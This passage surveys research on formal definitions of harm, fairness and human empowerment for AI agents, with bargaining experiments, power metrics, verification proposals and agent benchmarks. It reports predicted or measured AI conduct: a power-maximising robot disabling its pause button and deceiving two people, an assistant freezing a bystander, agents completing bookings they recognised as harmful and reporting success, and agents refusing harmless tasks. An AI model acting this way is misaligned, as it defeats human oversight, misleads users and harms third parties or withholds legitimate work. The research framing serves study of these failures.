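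The remedy was a norm-adaptive policy, which can follow different norms in different circumstances. The agent has a set of acceptable welfare functions and starts with one of them. If its partner seems to follow another welfare function, the agent picks again from its own set. It punishes its partner only if no such function explains the partner's behaviour. Without this check, tit-for-tat agents in the asymmetric Coin Game sometimes punished moves their partners meant to be fair.

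These are the average scores for tit-for-tat agents in that game. The inequity-averse function is the sum minus a penalty for unequal rewards.

| One side accepts | Other side: sum only | Other side: inequity-averse only | Other side: either |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequity-averse only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The same disagreement scores 0.12, but 0.92 if the two sides swap standards, probably because the sides have different roles. In the low-scoring case, each side seems to insist on the standard that favours it, while in the high-scoring case each seems to leave the larger share to the other. If one side becomes flexible, the score rises from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which side. In the repeated game with payoffs (4, 1) and (2, 2), coordination failed only when the agents shared no acceptable welfare function.

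The experiments made this easier than it would be in practice. Each agent knew the other's rewards exactly, and the programmers wrote both the list of welfare functions and the rule for switching between them. Stastny and colleagues also discarded some runs, including those where an agent trained to maximise the sum had learned the egalitarian outcome instead.

### Why an owner might prefer a stubborn agent

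A flexible agent that meets a stubborn one ends up playing by the stubborn one's norm. Suppose two owners decide in advance whether to deploy a flexible agent or one that insists on its favourite outcome. If we ignore the rounds that the agents lose while finding a match, the (4, 1) and (2, 2) game gives the owners these average payoffs:

| | Second agent insists on S | Second agent is flexible |
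| --- | --- | --- |
| First agent insists on B | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| First agent is flexible | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

Each owner does best with a stubborn agent if the other's is flexible, and with a flexible one if the other's is stubborn. The bargaining problem has therefore moved from the agents to their owners. Stastny and colleagues describe a switch to a flexible agent as an improvement that leaves neither side worse off. That is true when the other agent is stubborn, but when it is flexible, the switch lowers the payoff of the owner who switches by 1.

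Partial stubbornness also delays coordination. Suppose both agents pick again after every clash. If each picks B or S with equal probability, they match half the time and lose an average of one round before matching. If each picks its favourite 90 percent of the time, they match only 18 percent of the time and lose an average of between four and five rounds.

Stastny and colleagues prove that no design fully escapes this problem. Suppose two pairs of policies each maximise a different welfare function, and each pair is in equilibrium, so that neither agent can gain by deviating from it. If an agent from the first pair meets an agent from the second, neither can get more than the lower of its payoffs in the two pairs, because otherwise it would have had a reason to deviate in one of them.

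In the example, the limits are 2 for the first agent and 1 for the second. They could reach these limits by meeting at B a third of the time, meeting at S a third of the time and clashing the rest of the time. They can't clash any less often unless at least one of them becomes exploitable. But if each punishes the other's departure from its norm forever, the first plays B and the second plays S in every later round, and both get nothing.

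### Compatibility within a population

Since 2021, some researchers have started from the conventions that a population already has instead of a list of welfare functions. Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin (2025), in *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents*, model people as players of a long repeated game who have private preferences, and define two properties:

- **Consistency.** Whoever its partner is, an agent very probably does almost as well as it would have done with the best single action, chosen in hindsight.
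- **Compatibility.** When two agents play together, both very probably get nearly as much as they would in some Nash equilibrium of a single round that no other equilibrium improves on for both.

A group is socially intelligent if every member is consistent and every pair of members is compatible. Neither property is enough alone. Consistent agents can settle into habits that are bad for everyone, so an AI system can't learn anything better by watching them. Compatible agents might use a secret handshake and never cooperate again after one mistake, so an outsider would have to imitate them perfectly.

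With both properties, an AI system can imitate people just long enough to learn its partner's preferences. It then commits to a fixed strategy to which the partner's best response leaves the partner at least as well off as before, and a consistent partner will adapt to it. Çelikok and colleagues prove a bound on how much the partner can lose under this approach. The imitation phase accounts for most of the data requirement. With two actions, one factor in the bound is 256 for three rounds of imitation and more than four trillion for twenty, so keeping the imitation phase short helps a great deal.

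This definition suits bargaining problems better than the prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that always cooperates isn't consistent, because it would have gained at least 1 more point a round by defecting. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single round, so two agents that always defect count as socially intelligent.

In the (4, 1) and (2, 2) game, consistency rules out holding out forever, since an agent that keeps choosing B against S would do better by switching. But either outcome satisfies compatibility, so two populations could each be socially intelligent while following opposite conventions. Çelikok and colleagues measure the AI system's success by its "altruistic regret", which is how far the partner's payoff falls below what the partner would get in its worst efficient equilibrium. If the AI system is the first agent, that equilibrium is B, and the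 system can insist on B without incurring any altruistic regret. Their own strategy is better for the partner than the measure requires, because it preserves roughly what the partner was getting under the population's conventions. A less considerate agent could use the same commitment to exploit anyone who adapts.

People may also exploit systems that negotiate with them. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) suggests that people who learn that a language model tends to concede may rationally bargain harder.

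Others have built a standard of fairness into the negotiating system. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) uses Nash's product as the benchmark and argues that generative models miss it because they reproduce training data that is far from the best agreement. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) concludes from earlier experiments that training alone can't reliably make agents follow norms, and proposes enforcing the constraints when the system runs. This could help if both sides use the same system, but somebody would still have to get different systems to enforce the same standard. A simple shared rule can also lead to poor outcomes. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), outcomes were suboptimal in nearly half the rounds in which language models split a resource equally.

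*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes that AI negotiators make commitments to each other based on their values, including the norms they will follow in a wide range of situations. Two such agents could discover before they start that one favours B and the other S. But each owner would gain from announcing the norm that favours its own side, so the agents would need a way to check that the announcements are sincere.

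## Making human power the agent's objective

Every definition so far requires someone to know what people want or decide what they are entitled to. Some researchers try to avoid both by having the agent protect and extend people's ability to reach whatever goals they have. For example, a robot with this objective would unlock a door for someone without needing to know where they were going.

### Empowerment

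Most of this work starts from empowerment, a measure that Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. The empowerment of someone in state s is

max I( A ; S′ | s ),

where A is a sequence of actions, S′ is the resulting state, and I is mutual information, here a measure of how much the actions reveal about the result. The maximum runs over all ways of choosing the actions, so empowerment depends on what a person could do, whatever they actually do.

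If each action's result is fully predictable, the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of different results. A person who can reach four rooms has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment, and locking two of the rooms reduces this to 1 bit. Empowerment also falls when actions are unreliable. Two buttons that each light their own lamp give 1 bit, but if each lights the wrong lamp 10 percent of the time, they give 0.53 bits.

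*Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) proposes that a robot maximise three kinds of empowerment, one for each of Asimov's laws. The human's empowerment replaces the First Law, and the robot's own empowerment replaces the Third, since a broken robot has none. To replace the Second Law, which demands obedience, the robot maximises the influence of the human's actions on what the robot senses. This rewards it for staying within the human's reach and reacting predictably, so that people could learn which gestures steer it.

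In one of their simulations, a laser blocks a person's way but can't damage the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, though this makes a difference only when the person is close enough to walk past. They also describe a computer game by Christian Guckelsberger and colleagues, in which a companion character shot enemies that were about to kill the player. The companion's model treated all the player's actions as equally likely, including shooting the companion, so the companion kept out of the player's line of fire. It became less inclined to flee once the programmers had it assume that the player wouldn't kill it.

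Salge and Polani acknowledge that the robot must recognise people and know what they can do and perceive, and that the computation grows steeply with the number of steps the robot looks ahead. They add that a robot that looks only a few steps ahead would stop someone from falling into a pit, but would oppose an environmental rule that restricts people now and benefits them decades later.

### Empowering one person at another's expense

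Most work on empowerment has assumed one robot and one person. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) adds a bystander. In its gridworlds, an assistant learns to increase a user's empowerment without knowing anyone's goals. In two of the four main grids, the user and the bystander each earn a reward by touching a key and then reaching a star. They can stand on the star together, so they aren't competing.

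In one grid with a narrow hallway and a box, the assistant freed the user by pushing the box, which then blocked the bystander's way out. Stepping aside would have helped the user just as much. In another grid, the assistant could freeze the bystander for four time steps, and it learned to do so increasingly often. The results were similar when the assistant maximised the number of places the user could reach, or either of two other substitutes for empowerment.

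Yang and colleagues then moved the key and the goals to make 110 versions of the hallway grid. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, so the assistant couldn't block it with the box. These results show that the effect doesn't depend much on the humans' goals. But Yang and colleagues designed the hallway and started the user in a corner, so the results don't show how often the effect would happen in a home or hospital.

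The obvious remedy is to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. This increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of the 106 problem layouts and had no significant effect on it in the rest. But it also significantly lowered the user's reward, and a robot that helps bystanders by serving its owner less well may be hard to sell.

### From one goal to one person's power

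*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) replaces empowerment with a measure based on goals and adds it up in a way that favours the least powerful. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) revises the objective and derives much of it from axioms. Their robot has a model of the world and of how a person with any given goal would behave, but no beliefs about which goals people actually have. A goal is a set of states that a person might want the world to be in, and every state must belong to at least one goal.

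The 2026 version has five equations. The first gives a person's capability to attain one goal:

C(s) = 1 if the goal holds in state s,
C(s) = γₕ × E[ C(s′) ] if it doesn't hold yet,
C(s) = 0 if everything ends without it.

E is the average over the possible next states s′, and γₕ is a discount factor slightly below 1. If someone has a 90 percent chance of reaching a goal in ten steps and γₕ is 0.99, their capability is 0.9 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.81.

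The axioms require capability to depend only on the probabilities of different courses of events, to be zero only for unreachable goals, and to reach 1 only once the goal holds. Capability must also increase with its possible values one step later and satisfy a version of the independence axiom in Harsanyi's theorem. It must therefore have the form F( E[ f(C(s′)) ] ) for some increasing functions f and F. Heitzig and Potham chose the simplest pair for convenience, which makes capability a discounted probability. The result combines features of reachability and attainable utility, but measures what the human can do rather than what the agent can.

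The second equation combines all of one person's goals into individual power, in bits:

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ.

Four axioms imply that power must be based on a sum over goals: all goals count equally, a rise in any capability raises power, goals that are equally attainable in two situations do not affect which situation ranks higher, and adding an impossible goal changes nothing. Under a fifth axiom, moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power. Under a sixth, delaying everything equally leaves rankings unchanged. Together, the fifth and sixth require the exponent ζ to be above 1. The logarithm follows from a seventh axiom, that power over separate parts of life adds up. Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2 because it makes the scale symmetric: total control over k outcomes is worth log₂ k bits, and pure chance among them is worth −log₂ k bits.

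The exponent matters when outcomes are uncertain. Someone who can choose either of two certain outcomes has log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Someone who can choose either of two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has log₂ (4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits. Empowerment is 1 bit in both cases, although the second person can't be sure of getting any particular outcome.

### Adding up people

The third equation gives the aggregate power of everyone at one moment:

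P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI).

The sum runs over people, and ξ sets the aversion to inequality. With ξ = 1, two people produce these aggregates:

| First person's power | Second person's power | Aggregate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 1 | just under 1 |

In the first row, 2⁻³ + 2⁻³ = 1/4, and −log₂ (1/4) = 2. In the third row, 2⁻⁵ + 2⁻¹ ≈ 0.53, which gives 0.91. While the second person has only 1 bit, giving the first person more power cannot raise the aggregate above 1.

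As before, anonymity, an independence axiom and a requirement that everyone's power counts lead to a sum. Under a less common axiom, adding someone with unlimited power changes nothing. The exponential form follows if uniform delays leave rankings unchanged and the measure either favours transfers from the more powerful to the less powerful or limits how far one person's gain can offset another's loss. A final additivity axiom gives the logarithm. The axioms require ξ to be positive but don't determine its value.

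In 2025, Heitzig and Potham set ξ to 1 to protect a person's last binary choice. At this value, no gain to one other person who already has 1 bit can offset taking someone from 1 bit to 0, but gains to two such people can if each ends up with more than 2 bits. In 2026, Heitzig and Potham proved that the protection holds against k beneficiaries if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. Protecting one person against a thousand therefore requires a ξ of about 10, and against everyone on Earth about 33. At such values the aggregate depends almost entirely on whoever has the least power, so the robot would give almost no weight to anyone else.

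The formula also gives lower values for larger populations. One person with 3 bits gives an aggregate of 3, while two people with 3 bits each give 2. The model's list of people is fixed, so someone who dies or falls into a coma stays in the sum with about 0 bits, which greatly lowers the aggregate. But if the designer removed the dead from the list, the robot would gain from deaths, and if the designer added newborns, it would have a reason to prevent births. Heitzig and Potham expect problems of population ethics, and of deciding who counts as human, but don't resolve them.

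### Time, chance and the robot's choice

The fourth equation turns present power into long-term power:

L = −log₂ E[ ( Σ γᵣ^(u−t) × 2^(−ηP(u)) )^ρ ].

The sum runs over all moments u from the present t onwards, and γᵣ is the robot's own discount factor. The axioms allow the robot to be neutral about, favour or avoid power that is spread unevenly over time, and they allow the same three attitudes to uncertainty. Heitzig and Potham choose avoidance in both cases because they want the robot to smooth power over time and reduce risk. This choice makes η and ρ positive. Setting ρ = 1 also lets the robot compute L recursively.

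For a single moment with η = ρ = 1, a guaranteed aggregate of 3 has a long-term value of 3. An even chance of 5 or 1 has the same average but a long-term value of only 1.91, so the robot avoids the gamble.

The fifth equation gives the probability that the robot takes action a:

π(a) ∝ ( E[ 2^(−L(s′)) ] )^(−βᵣ).

An action worth one bit more is 2^βᵣ times as likely, or 32 times at βᵣ = 5. The policy only has to depend on L and make better actions more likely, and this standard formula does both. Heitzig and Potham avoid full maximisation because the measure almost certainly omits some important aspects of power, and a robot that fully maximised it might drive those aspects to terrible values. The drawback is that every available action keeps some probability, including, in one of the 2025 examples, flipping a switch that destroys the world.

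They also mention using L as a constraint, so that the robot would assist its owner in any way that isn't expected to lower long-term aggregate power. This might suit a hospital robot better than the joint objective Yang and colleagues tested, because the robot could still favour its user. Nobody has reported testing the constraint version.

### Predicted behaviour

Heitzig and Potham derive obedience from a case in which a robot can do task A or task B and the person wants one of them. If the robot simply does A, the person can attain only one goal and has 0 bits of power. If it labels one button A and the other B, and commits to doing the task the person selects, a fully rational person can attain either goal and has 1 bit. If it decides how to respond to each button but leaves the buttons unlabelled, the person has to guess, and power falls to log₂ (2 × 0.5²) = −1 bit. A robot that maximizes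 the person's power therefore labels the buttons and does the task the person selects.

People also press the wrong button, so the robot sometimes asks for confirmation. Suppose a person makes a mistake 10 percent of the time and γₕ is 0.99. By the 2026 formula, the person's capability to get the right task done is 0.89 if the robot obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for confirmation once and 0.958 if it asks twice, so it asks once. In the 2025 version it asks twice, because the calculation doesn't discount the time spent on the first attempt. If the order is irreversible, a robot that also values later power has another reason to wait, since carrying out the order ends the person's chance to reconsider. But it eventually obeys, because otherwise the person couldn't attain the goal.

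A robot whose objective is human power accepts being switched off only under certain conditions. In a Heitzig and Potham simulation, the robot keeps its pause button working if the chance of being paused at each step is below about 1 in 11. This limit applies when a person has 100 options with the robot's help and 90 while it is paused. By the same formula, the limit is about 1 percent if the person would have only 50 options during a pause. A more useful robot therefore allows less pausing, and one that overestimates its usefulness would disable the button by mistake. A robot with this objective usually disables a button that would destroy it, because the person would lose its help permanently.

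The 2025 paper also works through an example in which a robot could give someone a pill that causes a permanent coma. Having the pill adds an option, but taking it removes nearly all the others. If the person has 100 options and the robot's discount factor is 0.99, the robot provides the pill only if the chance that the person takes it is below about one in a million per step.

A robot that maximizes aggregate human power divides resources equally between two people if each unit adds the same amount of power. If each unit adds one bit, splitting ten units 5–5 gives an aggregate of 4, while giving all ten to one person gives about 0. If power rises steeply enough with resources, such as when it equals the square of a person's share, the robot gives everything to one person. Robots with this objective also tend to follow norms such as driving on the right, because people plan around these norms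 and collisions reduce their power.

Some of the predicted behaviour is less welcome. In one example, a robot opens boxes of switches and hands over those that people can read. It keeps the rest, which are the majority, because handing them over would delay opening the next box. The robot ends up with more power than the human without aiming for it.

In another example, two people each choose whether to cooperate. With correct beliefs about each other, one attains their goal for certain and the other with probability 1/3. If each wrongly believes that the other will defect, both cooperate and each succeeds with probability 3/4. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, the false beliefs raise the aggregate from −3.3 to −1.8, so the robot deceives both of them if it can. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for false beliefs about other people. This would have to be added to the objective because the power measure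 doesn't include it.

There is little experimental evidence so far. The one experiment from 2025 placed a person behind a locked door in a gridworld, and the robot treated every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. That is a good result for a robot that never guesses the person's goal, but the experiment included only one person, so it didn't test how the objective divides power among several people. The 2026 paper is purely theoretical and announces a companion paper on estimating power in larger settings.

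### The model of people and the list of goals

The robot needs to know how well people would pursue any goal they might have, but not which goals they actually have. Suppose a person choosing from a menu is e³ ≈ 20 times as likely to pick the right item as any particular wrong one. With ζ = 2, the robot offers 19 options. The person gets the right one only 53 percent of the time, but has 2.4 bits of power. With five options, the person would succeed 83 percent of the time but have only 1.8 bits.

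Heitzig and Potham present this result as a way to avoid overwhelming people, and it improves on empowerment, which favours unlimited menus. But most people would probably take the shorter menu. A ζ of 10 would cut the menu to two options, so its length depends heavily on a parameter chosen for its symmetry. If the robot also overestimates the person, and the ratio is really e² ≈ 7, the person finds the right item among 19 only 29 percent of the time.

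Such overestimates could be systematic. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models, especially of human behaviour, and lead to wishful thinking. They want independent researchers to look for such failures.

Someone also has to supply the list of goals. Because capability is a probability, it avoids the arbitrary scale of utility functions, where u and 2u represent the same preferences, but a similar arbitrariness returns in how finely the list divides outcomes. A prisoner who can choose among 1,024 wallpapers has 10 bits of power, while someone who is free to leave and can choose between two wallpapers has 2 bits, unless the list also includes the many things a person can do outside. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this distortion and offer an alternative in which every possible state of the world model is a goal, but the result then depends on how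 much detail the model contains about things like wallpaper.

### Power and wellbeing

Under the neutrality axiom, the ability to poison a well counts as much as the ability to dig one. Heitzig and Potham expect the robot to withhold the means of harming others, because victims lose power and the aggregate penalizes inequality. This reasoning holds when the attacker is strong and the victim is weak. But if a burglar with 2 bits of power takes one bit from an owner with 5, the aggregate rises from 1.83 to 2.42 at ξ = 1, just as it would if the owner had given the bit away to the burglar. The robot has a reason to stop the burglary only if it expects the theft to make people lose more power later, for instance by weakening norms they rely on.

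Pain is a more basic problem because it can be terrible without removing any options. If a person independently controls a lamp and a painkiller, and every combination is a possible goal, then each adds one bit of power. Losing control of the painkiller removes one bit whether the person is then always in pain or never in pain, and a robot that replaced the painkiller with two more lamps would increase the person's power. Severe pain usually also keeps people from working or concentrating, and the formula does count that loss.

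Heitzig and Potham base their idea of power on the economist Amartya Sen's capability approach, which judges how well off people are by what they are able to do. This is a reasonable proxy for the well-being of most adults, since people with many options can usually use one of them to relieve their pain. It works much less well for infants, who can suffer but can carry out very few plans. Mitelut and colleagues propose tracking agency separately from utility, which would allow an agent to consider both what people can do and how much they suffer.

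Heitzig and Potham suggest that the robot could start out ignorant of people's goals, learn which are likely and weight them accordingly, which would bring the proposal closer to an assistance game. Relief from pain would then count for far more than getting a third lamp. But the robot would have to infer what people want, as in the approaches this proposal was meant to replace, and it would give more weight to a burglar's likely goals too.

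## Putting a formal definition into a running agent

Before a formal definition can govern a real agent, engineers have to supply a model of the world, a way to recognise people and losses in it, and a check that the agent complies. Weld and Etzioni's planner needs a complete list of each action's effects. An agent that penalises counterfactual harm has to know how the same person would have fared under the default action, and one that follows Beckers and colleagues needs a default utility for everyone it might affect. A robot that protects human power has to predict how well people could pursue any goal they might have.

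### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI systems with a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee consists of a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

The world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next, rather than just one, because designers often can't justify a single probability. If the designer of a self-driving car knows only that between 1 and 5 percent of waiting pedestrians step into the road, the model includes every probability in that range. The safety specification assigns a number from 0 to 1 to each combination of a policy and a world model. In this example, the number could be the highest probability that the car injures a pedestrian. The verifier computes this number or proves a bound on it.

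If the car hits one in 1,000 of the pedestrians who step out, the worst case is 0.05 × 0.001, or one injury per 20,000 waiting pedestrians. The car passes if the public has agreed on a limit of one in 10,000. If the range went up to 20 percent, the worst case would be one in 5,000 and the car would fail. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people this way because an accurate model of human behaviour would probably be hard to inspect. This makes the system cautious, since the guarantee has to hold for every behaviour the model allows, however unlikely.

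In an appendix, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using the causal definition of harm by Beckers and colleagues for the specification (Halpern is an author of both papers). The appendix simplifies causation to the but-for test, while noting that the full definition is more complicated. Under that test, Batman's heart attack did not harm him, so an engineer who wanted to handle preemption would need the full version, which is much slower to compute. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition a starting point and say that implementing it in a complex world model is, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

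The specification also has to connect words such as "person" to sensor data. One option is to write the rules in logic and use trained neural networks to identify people. The proof then covers only what the network classifies as a person, so anyone the network fails to identify has no protection.

Narrow specifications are much easier to write. Dalrymple and colleagues mention DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, and computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials. But the specification in their sketch of a household robot includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", the phrase a formal definition was supposed to replace.

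Dalrymple and colleagues give two replies to critics who might say that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. The first is that the guarantee can account for the model's errors. If the model is wrong with probability at most one in 10,000 per step, a plan that the verifier has proved safe for 1,000 steps stays safe with probability at least 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90 percent. If the error rate is one in 1,000, this lower bound falls to 37 percent. The second is that an AI system that could reliably carry out dangerous plans would itself need an accurate model of the world, so such models must be possible. But a model inside a neural network could be accurate even if no one could read or audit it, and the proposal needs a model that people can trust.

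### What a proof cannot establish

Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who helped write the paper, had already described the main limit of this approach. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) distinguishes verification (whether engineers built the system right) from validity (whether they built the right system). A verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". The system can still behave badly if φ is false or ψ is the wrong requirement.

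Their example of a wrong requirement is a robot vacuum cleaner whose goal is to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will dump the same dirt and clean it up again and again. A proof that the robot maximises the dirt it collects would be correct but useless, because the requirement should have been about how clean the floor is. Nobody can prove that a requirement is the right one, because that would take a separate formal definition of "desirable", which would also need to be justified.

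Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, shows that no program can take an arbitrary agent and decide whether it will always act well. Jilk describes a standard of conduct as a set of good histories, where a history records everything an agent has perceived and done. The result assumes that some histories are bad and that the agent always has a good action available. It follows from Rice's theorem, a general limit on what programs can determine about other programs.

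The theorem doesn't rule out a proof about one particular agent. For example, it is easy to prove that an agent that never acts breaks no rule against acting. Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal requires only this kind of proof, so the theorem doesn't refute it. But developers would need a new proof after every change to the agent, which is especially hard for agents that learn.

Jilk suggests a design that is easier to verify, in which a separate program checks each proposed action against the standard and replaces any action that fails. Engineers could verify this "deontological governor" once and leave it in place while the agent learns. The standard would still have to be correct, and it would have to forbid the agent from tampering with the governor. If the rule "never kill a human" is written as a list of ways to kill, the list will always be incomplete, and an agent that gains from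 a death will look for a method that isn't on it. The rule "do not cause a human's death" avoids the list but depends on a definition of causation and a model of the consequences of actions.

A proof can also cover too little of the agent. A robot could have a decision module that can output only "good" or "bad" and always outputs "good". Its intentions would be provably good, but the proof wouldn't cover what its arms do. The programs that judged the trolley cases have a milder form of this problem, because programmers entered who was standing on each track. A robot would have to work that out from camera images, and the proof wouldn't cover mistakes it made in doing so.

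Dalrymple and colleagues respond that nearly every approach to AI safety needs some formal statement of what the system should do, and that an explicit statement at least lets regulators and the public examine it. They also suggest that AI systems could criticise specifications and find cases where two candidate specifications conflict. This would probably expose many errors like the one in the vacuum cleaner. People would still have to decide which candidate is right in each case, and they don't agree about cases like the officer and the drowning soldier.

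### What behaviour reveals about an agent's view of harm

Another possible specification forbids an agent from doing anything it believes to be harmful. To check compliance, an observer has to find out what the agent believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines how much an observer can infer about an agent's beliefs from its actions and their results. It assumes that the agent acts on an internal causal model that correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the training environment.

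The paper defines the harm an agent expects much as Richens and colleagues define harm, but it uses the agent's own beliefs about what would happen. Because the agent predicts survival rates correctly, the bounds on harm from trial data also apply to its estimate, so the estimate can't be smaller than any drop in survival that the decision causes.

The theorem as printed has different bounds, which are inconsistent with the paper's own definition. For two decisions that always succeed, these bounds would put the harm at 1, although neither decision can leave anyone worse off.

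For either treatment in Richens and colleagues' example, the agent's estimate of harm can be anywhere from 0 to 0.2 without affecting how the agent behaves. If half of patients survive without treatment but only 30 percent survive with it, the estimate is between 0.2 and 0.5, so the agent must expect some harm. An observer can therefore detect an agent that knowingly makes things worse on average, but not one that expects a treatment to kill some patients while saving more.

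Behaviour reveals even less about fairness. Suppose 70 percent of the patients in one group do well under some decision. The agent could believe that anywhere from 0 to 100 percent of the same patients would have done well had they belonged to another group. The difference between the two rates then lies between −0.7 and 0.3. This range includes zero whatever the observed rate, so no behaviour could show that the agent believes its decision is unfair.

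Predictions about new situations have a similar problem. The paper describes a medical AI that starts treating a new group of patients, whose blood pressure is controlled by a second drug. Two internal models fit all the AI's past behaviour equally well but imply opposite treatments for these patients. If the AI is pursuing some unknown goal instead of the measured outcome, its past behaviour doesn't narrow down which treatment it will choose at all. The paper presents these results as a reason to design explicit world models, as Dalrymple and colleagues propose.

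### Training on written principles

Companies that build language models take a less formal approach, describing in ordinary language how a model should behave and training it to follow the text. Anthropic does this with its constitution and OpenAI with its Model Spec. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, no specification, to level 7, which covers everything people might want. Level 2 is a natural-language text that an opaque AI system interprets.

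*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models follow such texts. The researchers split three documents into 118 statements: 46 from OpenAI, 49 from Anthropic's 2023 constitution and 23 from the rules for Sparrow, an earlier Google chatbot. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote test prompts, and the researchers kept 20 for each statement, or 2,360 in total. Sixteen models from six developers answered the prompts, and three of the models also judged whether each answer complied.

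In the main measure, each company's model answers the prompts for that company's document and then judges its own answers. Anthropic scored 0.816, OpenAI 0.759 and Google 0.64. The researchers deliberately chose prompts that would produce both compliant and non-compliant answers, so the scores don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. The ranking also partly reflects how demanding each document is. The models, which include Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now several generations old.

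One of the low scores shows the difference between verification and validity. Under OpenAI's document, the model was supposed to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic advice and state its lack of expertise. When a prompt described an emergency, models explained how to perform CPR, and the judges marked these answers non-compliant. Ahmed and colleagues think the models were right and the wording was wrong. A model trained to score well on this statement would learn to withhold instructions that could save a life.

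### Recognising a harm and committing it anyway

A model can understand a principle and still fail to act on it. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate a computer by reading the screen, clicking and typing. In one task, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for Mei Lin, a third party who takes no part in the conversation. According to one page, the session takes place in a hot tub at 40 °C. According to another, Mei is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. The request and each page are harmless on their own, so the agent can recognize the danger only by combining them.

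The benchmark has 150 such rules, which the researchers turned into 600 scenarios with five versions each. In one version, the danger is apparent only when details from different screens are combined. A harmless version changes a single fact, such as lowering the water temperature to 32 °C. In another, the user's instruction states the danger in one sentence. The designers defined each harmful booking as a condition on the website's server log, so no AI judge had to decide whether harm occurred.

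| Models | Harm carried out when spread across screens | Harm carried out when the user states it | Harmless twin completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten set-ups of general models, including DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi | 17.5–91.6% | 1.1–22.0% | 91.8–99.6% |
| GPT-6.1-sol, low effort | 3.6% | 0.0% | 83.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low effort | 0.0% | 0.0% | 78.4% |
| Claude Opus 5, high effort | 0.2% | 0.0% | 41.8% |
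| GPT-6.1-sol, high effort | 0.2% | 0.0% | 24.2% |

The models in the first row usually had the information they needed, since they opened the page with the decisive fact in at least 99.3 percent of the runs where the task led there. When shown the same pages and asked whether to proceed, the models that reasoned before answering answered that they should stop in 90 to 97 percent of the harmful cases and 9 to 15 percent of the harmless ones. As agents, these models still carried out 18 to 51 percent of the harms, and in over four fifths of those cases they had answered that they should stop when asked. One DeepSeek model noted the conflict in its reasoning in 81 to 87 percent of its harmful runs, then confirmed the booking and reported success.

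The warning's location made a large difference. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash caused harm in about 58 percent of runs when the warning was in an email on the screen, but in only 14 percent when the user quoted the same sentence in the instruction. The model ignored spending limits on the screen even more often, so the problem isn't specific to safety. Adding a general instruction to check the screen for danger lowered the same model's rate from 77.6 to 55.5 percent.

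Zhou and colleagues also tried something close to Jilk's governor by pausing the agent on the last page and asking it whether the booking should go ahead. This reduced harmful bookings by only 5 percentage points without reasoning and 12 with it. The agent said to stop in 29 to 45 percent of harmful cases if the fact about the person was on the page in front of it, but in only 2 to 14 percent if it had read the fact in an earlier email. This suggests that a governor would need to check the whole history, as Jilk's would.

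The Claude and GPT models show that agents can avoid nearly all these harms, but most of them also left much harmless work undone. Claude Opus 5.5 stopped without booking in 21 percent of the harmless cases. The high-effort version of GPT-6.1-sol mostly ran out of steps, so its low rate of harm is weak evidence about its judgment. A harm score alone would rank an agent that does nothing at the top, just as a default of doing nothing does.

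### Scoring cooperation

Tests of cooperation have to vary the partners as well as the tasks. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter describe intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) build on this idea in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. They define cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve mutual gains in a wide range of environments and with a wide range of partners, and they measure it in Concordia, a text-based simulator.

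Each test combines a set of rules with a group of other players. In "resident" mode, copies of the tested agent make up the majority, which shows whether their cooperation survives a few outsiders. In "visitor" mode, the tested agent joins a majority of other players and has to learn their conventions. The designers classify strategies as cooperative or non-cooperative in advance, and the score depends on the share of players who cooperate.

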